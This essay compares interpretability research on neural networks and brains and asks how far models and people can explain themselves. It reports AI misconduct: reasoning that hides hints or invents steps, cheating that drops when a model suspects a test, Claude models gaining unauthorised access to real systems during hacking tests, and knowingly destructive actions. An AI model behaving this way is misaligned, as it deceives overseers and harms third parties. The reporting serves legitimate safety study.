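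The facts a network stores may be incompressible while the procedure for using them is simple. Nobody can summarise a telephone directory, but one sentence can explain how to look up a name. Claude's route from Dallas to Texas to Austin looks like such a procedure. The model has to store each city and capital separately, but it may combine them in much the same way for many states. Lillicrap and Kording are right that a compact account could not replace such a network, because it would lack the facts, but it could still explain how the network reaches an answer. It is an open question whether most of what language models do follows simple procedures or depends on detail that cannot be summarised. Lillicrap and Kording allowed in 2019 that someone might yet find a good description of a trained network.

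Their own kind of explanation also has a gap. Zhao's team could not have used it to predict which of its small networks would learn to count, because that depended on the random starting weights. But it would have given an investigator nearly everything they needed to know about the models in *AuditBench*. Anyone who had read the documents or conversations that Sheshadri and colleagues used for training would have known the hidden behaviour without running any tests.

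## Direct comparisons of artificial networks with brains

Whether findings about artificial networks also hold for brains depends on how alike the two are. To compare them, researchers usually show a network and a brain the same pictures or text, then measure how well the network's activations predict the brain's responses.

### How to score a network against a brain

Suppose a monkey and an image network both see 1,000 photographs. For each photograph, researchers have the activations of one layer of the network, a₁ to aₙ, and the firing rate of one neuron, y. They use 800 of the photographs to find the weights that make this formula fit the neuron best:

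predicted y = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

They then use the same weights to predict the neuron's responses to the other 200 photographs, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the recordings. Neuroscientists call such a formula an encoding model.

The correlation cannot reach 1, because recordings are noisy. A neuron may fire ten spikes the first time a monkey sees a picture and fourteen the next time, even though the picture is the same. Researchers therefore estimate the highest correlation that any model could reach, called the noise ceiling, and divide the model's correlation by it. If the correlation is 0.24 and the ceiling is 0.32, the score is 75%. Some teams instead report the share of explainable variation that the model explains.

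A high score means that the network's activations contain the information that makes the neuron's response vary across those pictures, but not that any unit works like the neuron. Researchers choose separate weights for each neuron, so networks that work quite differently can all score well.

*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tested how serious this problem is by using artificial judgments that came from a known model. The researchers first fitted twenty vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which object in a group was the odd one out. They then used each model to produce artificial judgments, fitted all twenty to those, and checked whether the model that had produced them ranked first. Even with millions of judgments, it did not always rank first.

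### Networks trained to recognise objects

The method's first major success was in vision. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects, while the monkeys viewed 5,760 images. The images showed things such as faces, chairs and boats at many angles, on unrelated backgrounds.

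Yamins and colleagues tested thousands of networks and found that those better at naming objects also predicted neurons' responses better. The networks best at naming objects, which the researchers selected without using brain data, predicted the responses as well as networks selected for that purpose.

The team then built a larger network that could match people at recognising objects. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variation, about twice as much as the best earlier model, and its middle layers predicted V4, an earlier stage of the visual pathway. The network predicted the neurons that respond to kinds of object significantly better than an imaginary model with perfect knowledge of the categories did, so it had captured more than the categories alone.

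### Images designed to drive chosen neurons

Many properties occur together in photographs, so a network can predict a neuron's response from a property that doesn't drive it. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo set a harder test in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019). They used an image network to build encoding models of sites in monkeys' V4. Then they adjusted the pixels of new images to raise the predicted response, as Olah did for artificial units, and showed the monkeys these images.

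One aim was to push a chosen neural site beyond its strongest response to natural images, and the synthesized images typically did so by about 40%. The other was to excite one site while keeping others quiet, even when all the sites responded to the same part of the scene. Bashivan and colleagues controlled groups of sites better than anyone before them, but called this control "not yet perfect".

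This is the strongest causal evidence for such models, because the researchers chose in advance which neurons would respond and the images looked nothing like ordinary photographs. But they intervened on what the monkey saw, not on the steps between its eye and V4, so a different sequence of steps could produce the same responses. Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* quotes DiCarlo making a modest claim for the model: "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful".

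Later experiments extended the method. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* reports that images selected or generated with a network changed activity in people's visual regions as intended. In 2026, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* tested which changes to an image barely affect a neuron's response. For each neuron, the researchers designed images that differed from the image that excited it most, but that a model predicted would excite it nearly as much. Control images that were closer to the most exciting image, pixel by pixel, drove the neurons only 55% as strongly as the designed ones. The model had therefore captured which differences affect a neuron's response, not just how similar two images look overall.

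### Language models and the position of a sentence

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to 43 language models. It used three sets of brain recordings from people who read passages, read single sentences or listened to stories. Two sets came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, and the third came from electrodes on the brain.

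The model GPT-2 XL scored close to 100% on the passages and the sentences, and 32% on the stories. However, the noise ceiling for the passages was a correlation of only 0.32, so even a perfect score there accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the recordings.

Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to get higher brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Even untrained models with random weights scored well above chance, which suggested that their design was somewhat brain-like.

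In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) found that these results depended on how Schrimpf's team had divided the data. The team had assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random. But brain signals change slowly, so responses to the four sentences of a passage tend to be alike regardless of their content. If three of the sentences are in the fitting set, a formula can predict the response to the fourth because that sentence belongs to the same passage.

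Hadidi and colleagues built such a formula, with no information about the words, and GPT-2 XL did not significantly outperform it on any of the three datasets. When they held out whole passages instead, the formula necessarily scored zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero. Among models that use context, the link between how well they predicted words and how well they predicted brain activity disappeared.

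They then asked to what extent simple properties of the text could explain GPT-2 XL's remaining success. One was position, or how far into a passage, sentence or story a word or sentence comes. Another was word rate, the number of words per brain measurement. For the passages, they added static word vectors, which represent a word by the same list of numbers in every context, so "bank" has the same numbers in "river bank" and "savings bank".

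| Recordings | Simple properties | Share of GPT-2 XL's success they explain |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, fMRI | Position, word rate and static word vectors | Over 85% |
| Sentences, electrodes | Position and word rate | Over 80% |
| Stories, fMRI | Position and word rate | Nearly 100% |

For untrained GPT-2 XL, position and word rate explained over 98%. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) had explained how a random network can contain such information. Its units turn inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero. If the average is 0.1 per word and researchers add up the activations for a sentence, five words give 0.5 and ten give 1, so the total reflects the sentence's length.

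However, a formula based on position may partly reflect real language processing, because activity at many sites in the electrode recordings rises during a sentence as its meaning builds up. Hadidi and colleagues say their analysis cannot separate the effect of position from that of language processing.

### What survives the controls

In *Open reviews* (2025), a neuroscientist who reviewed an earlier version of this work agrees with the criticism but warns against applying it to the whole field. Schrimpf's recordings came from small groups, and much of the material was unlike ordinary speech. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King had found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in recordings from about 100 people, without shuffling the data. Hadidi and colleagues accept this. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one had shuffled its data.

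*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) offers further support for a real match. It compared ordinary language models with similar networks trained on proteins, and found that the match with the brain was specific to models trained on human language. Information about position was again important, but several models still scored above average without it.

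*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports a much more negative result. Jia required a model to beat controls such as random numbers, or its own activations shifted in time so that they no longer matched the words. None of 146 overall comparisons passed. But only 35 of 414 simpler comparisons produced any positive correlation, so the analysis mostly failed to reproduce even the basic match that other teams report. Comparisons between one brain recording and another passed in one dataset but failed in another. The negative result may therefore reflect the data and the fitting more than the language models.

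Even a genuine match would not show that the brain's goal is to predict words. In Schrimpf's tests, GPT-2 XL's middle layers matched the brain better than its output layer, which is closest to the prediction. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* argues that learning to predict text produces features useful for many language tasks, and that a brain would need similar features whatever its goal. Brain scores therefore only weakly support Agüera y Arcas's suggestion that prediction is the whole of intelligence.

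*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* fits this explanation. The researchers trained models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well, and the models became worse on a wide range of language tests. So the features that predict brain activity seem useful for understanding language.

Mismatches between networks and brains can be informative too. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the brain responses GPT-2 XL failed to predict often involved social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Further training on these subjects improved the match, at least for stories.

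### Good scores and unhuman mistakes

In 2022 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that networks with high brain scores fail many ordinary psychological experiments. These experiments usually separate properties that occur together in nature. For example, if a picture has the outline of a cat but the skin of an elephant, people generally call it a cat, while many standard image networks of the time called it an elephant. Ordinary photographs of cats show both the shape and the fur, so a network that relies on texture can predict the activity of a neuron that responds to shape.

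Defenders replied that such failures show how to improve the models, and that no rival theory could predict both neural responses and behaviour for any given photograph. Larger networks have since relied much more on shape. That answers this example, but not the general objection that researchers cannot tell from a good score on natural images which property a network uses.

The same problem arises with reasoning. Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model writes before answering predicts how long people take on the same problems. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that this correlation does not establish a shared cause. Multiplying longer numbers takes more steps by almost any method, so two systems can both take longer without reasoning alike.

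Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied which differences between inputs networks ignore. Any system that recognises dogs has to disregard some differences between pictures, such as where the dog is standing. Feather and colleagues started with noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural picture or sound. Later layers then receive almost no information that could distinguish the adjusted noise from the natural input.

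If networks ignored the same differences as people, people should also recognise the altered noise as a dog. When the researchers matched late layers, people often could not recognise it at all. Other networks often failed too, so each network ignored some differences that other networks did not. Networks with better brain scores did not reliably produce more recognisable images. The mouse experiment does not contradict this, because it used models fitted to single neurons at an early stage of vision, whereas Feather and colleagues tested whole layers of networks trained to recognise things.

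A stricter score might expose such differences. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling et al., 2026) compares a model's pattern of similarity to several visual regions with the pattern found between real brains. Models that matched one region equally well differed sharply on this test. Höfling et al. suggest that an ordinary score may be enough if the model is only used to predict neural activity, but not to claim that the brain computes in the same way.

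### Grid cells that depended on the set-up

Networks sometimes seem to develop the same features as brains. Grid cells, which neuroscientists discovered near the hippocampus of rats, fire when the animal reaches any point in a triangular grid across the floor. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere trained networks to keep track of position from speed and direction, and found units with grid-like patterns of activity. This suggested that brains have grid cells because tracking position requires them.

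In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks to track position. Most succeeded, but few developed grid-like units. The result depended heavily on how the researchers encoded the correct answers for training. Grid-like units could appear if each answer unit was active at one place and suppressed in a ring around it, but not if the answers were plain coordinates. Someone who already knew about grid cells could therefore keep changing the set-up until grid-like units appeared.

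Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that the choices were not arbitrary, because a mathematical theory predicts which set-ups produce grids. That is a good defence of the theory, but training more networks cannot show whether rats' own position signals have the suppressed ring.

### Do different networks converge?

Findings from artificial networks would transfer to brains more easily if all capable systems arrived at similar representations. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) lists a version of this idea among the main assumptions of interpretability research, namely that different models share the same features and circuits. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks become more alike as they become more capable because they are all modelling the same world.

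One argument for why artificial networks might resemble brains is that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Many rules can separate ten photographs of cats from ten of dogs, including one based on the colour of the carpet, but few can separate all cats from all dogs. A system that must handle many tasks at once has even fewer options. If brains face the same tasks as artificial networks, evolution and learning may have led them to the same solutions.

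Huh and colleagues compared image networks with language models by checking whether both represented the same items as most alike. The overlap was greater for better language models, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Huh and colleagues left open how much of the gap was noise. Most of these networks also learn from similar material by similar methods, so the overlap between them is limited evidence about a brain, which learns differently.

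Two systems can also represent the same things as similar and still use different procedures. But Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the procedure stayed much the same across model sizes and stages of training while the parts that carried it out changed. Anything that transfers from networks to brains is therefore more likely to be a procedure than a particular arrangement of units.

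### Testing a network's mechanism in a brain

A network can help neuroscientists even if it only roughly resembles a brain. Monkeys with damage to the perirhinal cortex, a region beyond the main visual pathway, had done well on some visual tests, while people with damage to the same region had done badly on others. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* modeled the visual pathway with an image network. The network had no equivalent of the perirhinal cortex but could still account for the monkeys' performance, so those tests could not show whether the region contributes to vision, and tests that the network fails would be more informative.

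A mechanism found in an artificial network is a hypothesis about the brain, and the evidence for it has to come from the brain. For example, when Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it arrives at Austin partly by first identifying the state as Texas, and people may do the same. Researchers could look for an epilepsy patient with a concept neuron for Texas, ask the same question, and see whether the neuron fires before the patient answers. If it did, they would still have to find out whether the answer depends on that activity, perhaps by disrupting it. If such neurons stayed silent across many patients and many similar questions, people probably get the answer some other way.

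## Explaining what a person or a model does

People explain one another's behaviour without recording neurons, and Sam Altman has argued that we can understand AI models in much the same way. In May 2024 the journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed him in front of an audience in Geneva. According to Digital Watch's machine-made transcript, *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Altman says that OpenAI has "certainly" not solved interpretability, and Thompson asks whether that is a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. Altman replies that "we don't understand what's happening in your brain at a neuron-by-neuron level", yet people can follow rules and explain why they think something. He adds that there are other ways to understand a system, and that the behaviour of these models is "extremely well characterized".

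Altman had made a similar point earlier that month. Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard* reports that he thought people could understand AI systems "in important ways". He was unsure whether anyone could know exactly what every artificial neuron was doing, or whether that was the right question.

Altman told Thompson that the more people understood about what happens inside models, the better, and that this could help to check claims about safety. But he thought companies could know enough to release a model without interpretability. For that to be true, a model's explanations of itself have to be informative, its past behaviour has to be a good guide to what it will do next, and researchers have to be able to answer the important questions about it without studying single units.

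### How well people explain themselves

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence that people are often wrong about why they did something. In one of their studies, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference.

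They also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that the swinging cord had helped. Maier had also found that twirling a weight on a cord was useless as a hint. People who saw the twirling weight before the swinging cord all credited the twirling weight.

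In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the pairs raised the average share of students who gave the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the pairs when asked for their reasons. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

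Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, not by looking back at the process that produced it. The best evidence comes from people who only read a description of the word-pair study. Their guesses about which pairs would have an effect resembled the students' own reports, and neither matched the real effects. If the students had been observing their own thoughts, their reports should have been more accurate than the outsiders' guesses.

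The studies are limited because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The questions also came after the choice, so the studies do not show that people could never observe a process while it was happening. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about in the stocking study. For example, a shopper who says a pair felt sheer may be right about how it felt, even if she preferred it because of its position.

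In daily life, plausible guesses are often correct. A driver who says she stopped because the light turned red is almost certainly right. But people's explanations are least reliable when the real cause is unexpected, which is when we most need them, and this makes Altman's comparison less reassuring. However, the researchers discovered the effect of position just by comparing shoppers' choices, without looking inside anyone's brain, which supports Altman's view that there are other ways to understand a system.

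### How well models explain themselves

Language models can also give a textbook explanation for something they did differently. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found several calculations running in parallel, including one that approximated the answer and another that worked out its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Nisbett and Wilson similarly argued that people's explanations of their own behavior come largely from their culture.

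Here Claude explained an answer it had already given. Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, and this text can be part of how they reach the answer, because the model reads it as it continues. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64, so the written reasoning matched what happened inside the model. But written steps may also be misleading. When Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When the question included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the suggested answer and made up steps that led to it.

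Researchers can test written reasoning without looking inside a model. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 a team at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate honesty.

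In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. A hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases with an acknowledgment in the reasoning ranged from about 40% to 90% across models, and depended more on training than on model size. A simple keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that short answers leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

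The exact percentages are uncertain, because the overall rates differed by up to 13 percentage points when Young used three methods to judge the same cases. A planted hint is also a special kind of influence, and a model could learn to mention hints without becoming more open about anything else.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore asked whether a model's explanation helps anyone predict what it will do next. They gave a model a short description of, say, a patient, and asked whether the patient had heart disease and why. Other AI models then had to predict its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

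gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the error rate falls from 30% to 21%, a gain of 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. For the 18 models tested, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations were therefore informative, but even the best left about two-thirds of the errors uncorrected.

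Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all the predictions were wrong after the predictors read the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on and kill four men, and making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve, so the principle it had stated could not have decided both cases.

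Models did better than Nisbett and Wilson's students in one respect. A model's own explanation improved the predictions more than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models know things about themselves that outsiders don't. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models predicted other models better the more similar they were, and had no further advantage in predicting themselves. So a nearly identical model might explain a model's answers as well as the model itself does.

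### Can a model observe its own activations?

Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested self-knowledge more directly, by adding a pattern to a model's activations and asking the model about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one trial in which he added the pattern for writing in capital letters while Claude answered a simple question. When he asked whether it noticed anything unusual, Claude reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept". Claude succeeded in only some of the trials, but the information could not have come from the text, which did not mention capital letters.

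In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that such a model might be detecting only that something is odd. They gave four open models a third kind of trial, in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept and did not alter its activations directly. The models often reported that their activations had been altered, even after instructions on how to tell the two kinds of influence apart. This result weakens Lindsey's conclusion but does not refute it, because the researchers could not test Anthropic's own model.

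They argue that even perfect detection would not show that a model has a description of its own state that it can use for other purposes. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations passed a certain total, and be right every time without having such a description. Showing that a model has one would require evidence from inside the model.

Other results show that models can describe some of their own habits accurately. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in which models trained to write insecure code could say that their code was insecure, although nobody had trained them to do so. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that when researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour and the behaviour then drifted, the explanations changed to match, even though the training examples still described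 the old behaviour. These results do not mean that a model can report how it reached a particular answer.

### The behavioural record

Altman's second kind of evidence is a system's past behaviour. This works with people partly because they are so alike. Before meeting a new colleague, we already know that she gets tired, can recognise faces and will probably not forget how to count. We can then learn a lot about her in a few weeks, because we only have to find out how she differs from other people.

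Models do not share this background with us. They can prove difficult theorems and still miscount the mugs in a picture, which we would not expect of a person. Altman told Thompson that it is a mistake to assume models are "human-like in their thinking, or capabilities, or limitations", and that he tries to think of them as "an alien intelligence". This is sensible advice, but it makes his comparison with Thompson's brain much weaker. If a model is alien, we can infer little about whether to trust it from the fact that we can trust people without studying their neurons.

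One great advantage of a model's record is its size. Millions of people can use copies of the same model, and a developer can run it on the same question a thousand times from the same starting point. But somebody has to find the important parts of such a large record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

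The rate of four in 481 million is very low partly because most of those transcripts offered no comparable opportunity. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. Some of these actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two figures come from different models and tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show that an overall rate can be a poor guide to what a model does in a particular situation.

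The incidents reduced Anthropic's confidence in its own record. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low.

### Models that suspect a test

A record of good behaviour is also less informative if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic checked for this before it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations examined transcripts of tests. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's report.

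| Model | Transcripts that scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Anthropic acknowledges that this affects how confident it can be in the model's safety. But cheema complains that the company says almost nothing about how, or even in which direction, the suspicion changes what the model does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

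peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect in one case. Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. The model had to complete a task that offered an obvious way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in only 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

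This result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still exploited a scoring flaw in an ordinary benchmark problem, so it does not behave well in every test. If the result holds more widely, though, a safety test that is recognizable as a test will make the model seem more honest than it is in use. People also behave better when watched, but we know roughly how much better, and we usually see them at other times too.

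### Which level answers the question?

Many neuroscientists share Altman's doubt that the neuron-by-neuron question is the right one. In 2017 John Krakauer, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on emergence in language models, and several colleagues argued that neuroscientists had put too much effort into recording and altering neurons and too little into studying behaviour. They noted that a complete map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain what the worm does. They argued that researchers need to know what a behaviour is for, when it occurs and what its parts are before they can explain how a brain produces it, because otherwise they cannot tell which of the brain's countless signals matter. David Marr had similarly argued that bird flight is easier to understand by starting with aerodynamics than with feathers.

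He and colleagues apply this to deception by AI models. Before researchers look for a deception circuit, they should decide what counts as a lie for a model and find out which situations lead it to lie. They can then ask how the model represents both the truth and what it intends to say, and only then which units are involved. In 2024, He and colleagues thought most research had gone straight to the last question.

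An explanation of a model's behavior can be useful without mentioning a single unit, as the flattering version of GPT-4o shows. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an account of what had gone wrong. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed this had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The explanation is plausible because people often like agreeable answers, and OpenAI could use it to decide what to change.

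This is the kind of explanation Lillicrap and Kording recommended, based on a network's goal and training. Simon and colleagues think such explanations have a good chance of becoming a real science, because developers can record everything that goes into training. They say the difficulty is complexity rather than secrecy. OpenAI's explanation had this weakness too. It came after the event, and the same people had known about the new reward before the release but had not predicted its effect.

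The hacking incidents need explaining at yet another level. In all four, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. Someone who has read the instructions will see that the model was doing what it had been asked to do, but on the real internet instead of in a simulation. The attacks alone might suggest that it wanted to harm the companies. The instructions do not fully excuse the behaviour, which Anthropic judged misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The researchers could tell this from the transcripts, without measuring any activations.

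Other questions are hard to answer without looking inside. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, as a model might if it did not recognise that it was breaking a rule. However, Anthropic reported that its analysis of the model's internal states indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while it carried them out. This affects the remedy, because teaching a model the rule helps only if it has not already learned it. Still, a feature for "this is not allowed" could be active without affecting what the model does.

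OpenAI researchers found stronger evidence of this kind in 2025. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving wrong advice about a single subject, sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations too. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after such training, and found a feature associated with the speech of unpleasant characters. Strengthening this feature made a model behave worse, and weakening it made a model trained this way behave better. The feature also helped predict which models would misbehave. These results explained why such different kinds of bad behaviour appeared together, which a list of the models' answers could not have done.

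### Two aims for interpretability

People who want to look inside models disagree about how much they need to find. In 2025 Amodei proposed an ambitious goal, the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI scanner that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Developers would scan each new model for tendencies to deceive or seek power, train it further to correct any problems they found, and scan it again. He bet that this would be possible within five to ten years, but worried that AI might become extremely powerful sooner. He said Anthropic wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

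Neel Nanda, who had worked out how a small network adds modulo 113, and his colleagues at Google DeepMind came to doubt that anyone would completely reverse-engineer a large model in time to be useful. In late 2025 they argued for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers start from a specific safety problem, try the simplest method that might solve it, and measure success on a task with a clear result. Under this approach, researchers need nothing more elaborate if reading the model's reasoning or asking it questions works.

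Recent experience mostly supports Nanda's view. Simple probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and in the tests with planted behaviours, the most successful tools made the model produce more varied text. Anthropic also uses interpretability pragmatically when it measures how often its models suspect they are being tested, which answers one practical question without a complete account of the model.

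The full scan Amodei aims for might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to look for, an advantage that is hard to replace. But even he does not need to know what every unit does, just as a doctor can find a tumour on an MRI scan without knowing what any single neuron near it does. He and Altman could agree on this narrow point, though Amodei considers it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work.

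### What an internal account must predict

A description of a model's activations can be accurate without explaining what the model does. To explain behaviour, it should let people predict something they could not have predicted from the behaviour alone. The measure that Mayne and colleagues use for self-explanations would also work here. One group would see a model's past answers, and a second group would also see the description of its activations. If the second group predicted the model's answers to new questions no better than the first, the description would have added nothing.

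The questions have to be well chosen. Behaviour alone is enough to predict that Claude will say 95 when asked for 36 plus 59. An account of a model's internals is most valuable when two hypotheses fit everything the model has done so far but lead to different predictions about what it will do next. For example, a model that is honest and a model that is honest only when it recognises a test may give identical answers in every test.

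The account should also let researchers predict what an intervention will change and what it will leave the same. Suppose Anthropic's researchers believe they have found the features with which Fable 5.2 recognises a test. They could suppress these features and repeat peralice's experiment. If the features cause the better behaviour, the line about a benchmark should no longer reduce cheating from 34% to 7%, but the model should be as good at the task as before. Suppressing unrelated features equally strongly should not have this effect. If cheating still fell to 7%, the researchers would have found features that are active during tests but do not cause the better behaviour.

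A successful result would explain only one change in one model's behaviour. Anthropic could still use it to judge how far to trust some of its safety tests, which it could not do from the model's own explanations or its results in those tests. For now, only Anthropic could run the experiment, because it keeps the model's weights secret.
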